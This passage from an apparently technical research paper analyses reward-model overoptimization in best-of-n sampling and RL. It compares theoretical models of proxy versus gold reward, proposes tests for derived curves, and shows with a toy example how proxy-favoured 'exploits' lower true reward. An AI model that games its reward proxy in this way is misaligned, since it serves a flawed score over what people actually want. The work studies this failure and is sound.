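The theory can't produce overoptimization. Its proxy is the posterior mean, the expected gold reward of each response given the comparison data T. Let J be the response that a policy chooses, and let π(i) be the probability of response i given T and the admissible set. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,R_J = \mathbb{E}\sum_i \pi(i)\,\mathbb{E}[R_i\mid T] = \mathbb{E}\,\hat r(J),$$

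so expected gold reward equals expected proxy reward for every policy that uses only this information. A larger KL budget never lowers the best achievable proxy reward, so it never lowers the gold reward either. The derived curve rises like √K and then levels off near K = log(pM).

Aouad and colleagues recommend a budget of about log(pM) and warn that a larger one risks overoptimization. In their model, a larger budget neither helps nor harms, so the warning rests on the measured curves. The experiment doesn't test the recommended budget, because the fits cover only how the peak's height varies with M, not its position or the shape of the curve in K. If the theory is right about the budget, the best n should grow roughly as a power of M.

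The identity implies that if gold reward falls while proxy reward rises, the proxy can't be a posterior mean for the responses under test. It must overestimate the average gold reward at some high proxy scores.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a closely related model and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its agent knows which outcomes it can bring about and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The true rewards of different outcomes are again independent, and the proxy contains a limited number of bits of information about them. Attainability, the average probability that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome, corresponds to p.

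In their simplest case, an outcome is safe, with reward 1, with probability q, and otherwise has reward 0. To achieve an average reward of V > q, the proxy needs at least

$$\frac1p\left(V\log_2\frac{V}{q}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-q}\right)$$

bits. With q = 0.01, V = 0.5 and an attainability of one in a million, that is 2.3 million bits. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons could not be enough.

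This theorem holds even when the proxy is a posterior mean, so that property doesn't explain the different conclusion. The conclusions differ because the models assume different starting points. In the model of Aouad and colleagues, the reference policy is exactly as good as a random admissible response. Marklund and colleagues assume that uninformed behavior is much better than a random attainable outcome. In their example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and does no harm, while a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world. The proxy doesn't include this initial advantage, so its reward for the starting behavior is too low. Optimization can then raise the proxy reward while removing the advantage.

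This mechanism largely doesn't affect best-of-n, because all its candidates come from the reference policy. Reinforcement learning can produce text that the reference policy would almost never write, so the mechanism could matter there.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that mild optimization can help. However few bits are available, some combination of proxy and tilting strength improves on the starting value, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in quality. The model therefore allows the value to rise and then fall below its starting level. It gives no formula for the height or position of the peak, so we can't compare it with a fitted curve in d.

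*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a later paper by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), proposes a way to measure how bad a fall is. It places harm on a scale between the value without any agent and the usually much lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. On a gold-reward plot, the reference policy's average could serve as the first value and the average for random text as the second.

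### How to judge a derived curve

Experimenters should first choose the KL measure for the horizontal axis, before fitting, because otherwise they can stretch a wrong curve until it matches the data. For best-of-n, they should report n and correct the KL formula if responses repeat. For trained policies, they should use the same KL estimator in every run. The derivation should also assume the same optimizer as the experiment, since a curve for the tilted policy can differ greatly from one for best-of-n.

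Next, the theory should predict results that nobody has measured yet, as Gao and colleagues did when they extended best-of-n to n = 60,000. The predictions must cover a range where rival formulas disagree. If Aouad and colleagues had fitted their law up to M = 30,000 and then predicted the result at 300,000, √log M would have implied a total rise 1.50 times the one already seen, and log M would have implied a total rise 1.59 times as large. The difference is small but still tests the law, and it is easy to calculate before paying for the experiment.

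Simulations that satisfy the theory's assumptions cannot replace tests against real data. Yano and colleagues drew scores for correct and incorrect answers from normal distributions and found that accuracy followed their derived formula. This confirms the algebra and the approximations, but it is no evidence that real reward models produce normally distributed scores.

Rival formulas should have the same number of free coefficients. Aouad and colleagues followed this rule, but two of their three rivals were easy to beat. A stronger rival would level off as M grows. With at most 8,192 candidates, even selecting by gold score would gain only about 3.8σ if gold scores were normal, so the peak can't keep growing like √log M when n is capped.

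The turning point and the zero crossing test a curve's shape better than its overall fit does. The two published formulas put the zero crossing at different multiples of the peak's d, and with independent reward error the curve never crosses zero. Measuring these points takes many prompts, because each prompt contributes only one response when n equals the size of the pool. With 128 prompts, the standard error there is about 0.09 standard deviations of gold reward.

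The average gold reward at each proxy rank is a more precise measurement, and it determines the entire best-of-n curve. With 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, the top 0.1% of ranks contains about 1,000 responses, which reduces the standard error to about 0.03. The averages also show which proxy errors matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example of an error that doesn't matter: adding a constant to every gold reward produces a proxy whose scores are wrong, but best-of-n still selects the same responses.

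We could also use this function, once measured, to correct the proxy. If we rank responses by the average gold reward at their proxy rank instead of by the proxy score, best-of-n picks the candidate with the highest expected gold reward given its proxy rank, so the average gold reward over prompts can't fall as n grows. The new score is the posterior mean of the gold reward given only the proxy rank.

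### Averages over prompts

A formula that fits the average over many prompts may not describe any single prompt. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a clear example in a simpler setting, where a model makes k attempts at each math problem and succeeds if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. But the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrank like a power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential pattern on individual problems from a set of 128, using the Pythia family of models.

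The power law comes from the mixture of easy and hard problems. If p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

At large k, nearly all the remaining failures come from the few problems with a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the exponent of the power law depends only on how common such problems are, so the law can't be derived from how a model solves a single problem.

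The same can happen with overoptimization, as an example with two prompts shows. On each prompt, good responses (gold reward 1) and bad ones (gold reward −1) are equally common, and the proxy ranks the good ones higher. It ranks a few exploits (gold reward 0) above both. Exploits make up 1% of the responses on prompt A and 0.01% on prompt B.

| n | d | Prompt A | Prompt B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
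| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 1.56 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 2.17 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 2.65 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Prompt A loses nearly all its gold reward by n = 300 and then stays flat. Prompt B stays almost flat until n = 300 and loses most of its gold reward after n = 1,000. Their average falls smoothly over the whole range. Between n = 30 and n = 60,000, it stays within 0.1 of a straight line in d, although neither prompt declines steadily there. A theorist who saw only the average might look for a nonexistent mechanism that makes gold reward fall in proportion to d.

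Experimenters should therefore fit prompts separately, or at least in groups with similar turning points. A single prompt's curve is noisy at large n, and grouping prompts by a noisy turning point would create false declines by selecting curves that happened to peak there by chance. To avoid this, experimenters can split each prompt's responses in half, using one half to assign the prompt to a group and the other to measure its curve. The theory can then predict each group's curve, and combining these predictions should reproduce the average curve without further adjustment. Schaeffer and colleagues used a similar approach for repeated attempts. They first estimated the distribution of success rates across problems, then calculated the power law from it. In synthetic tests, this gave about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the average curve directly.
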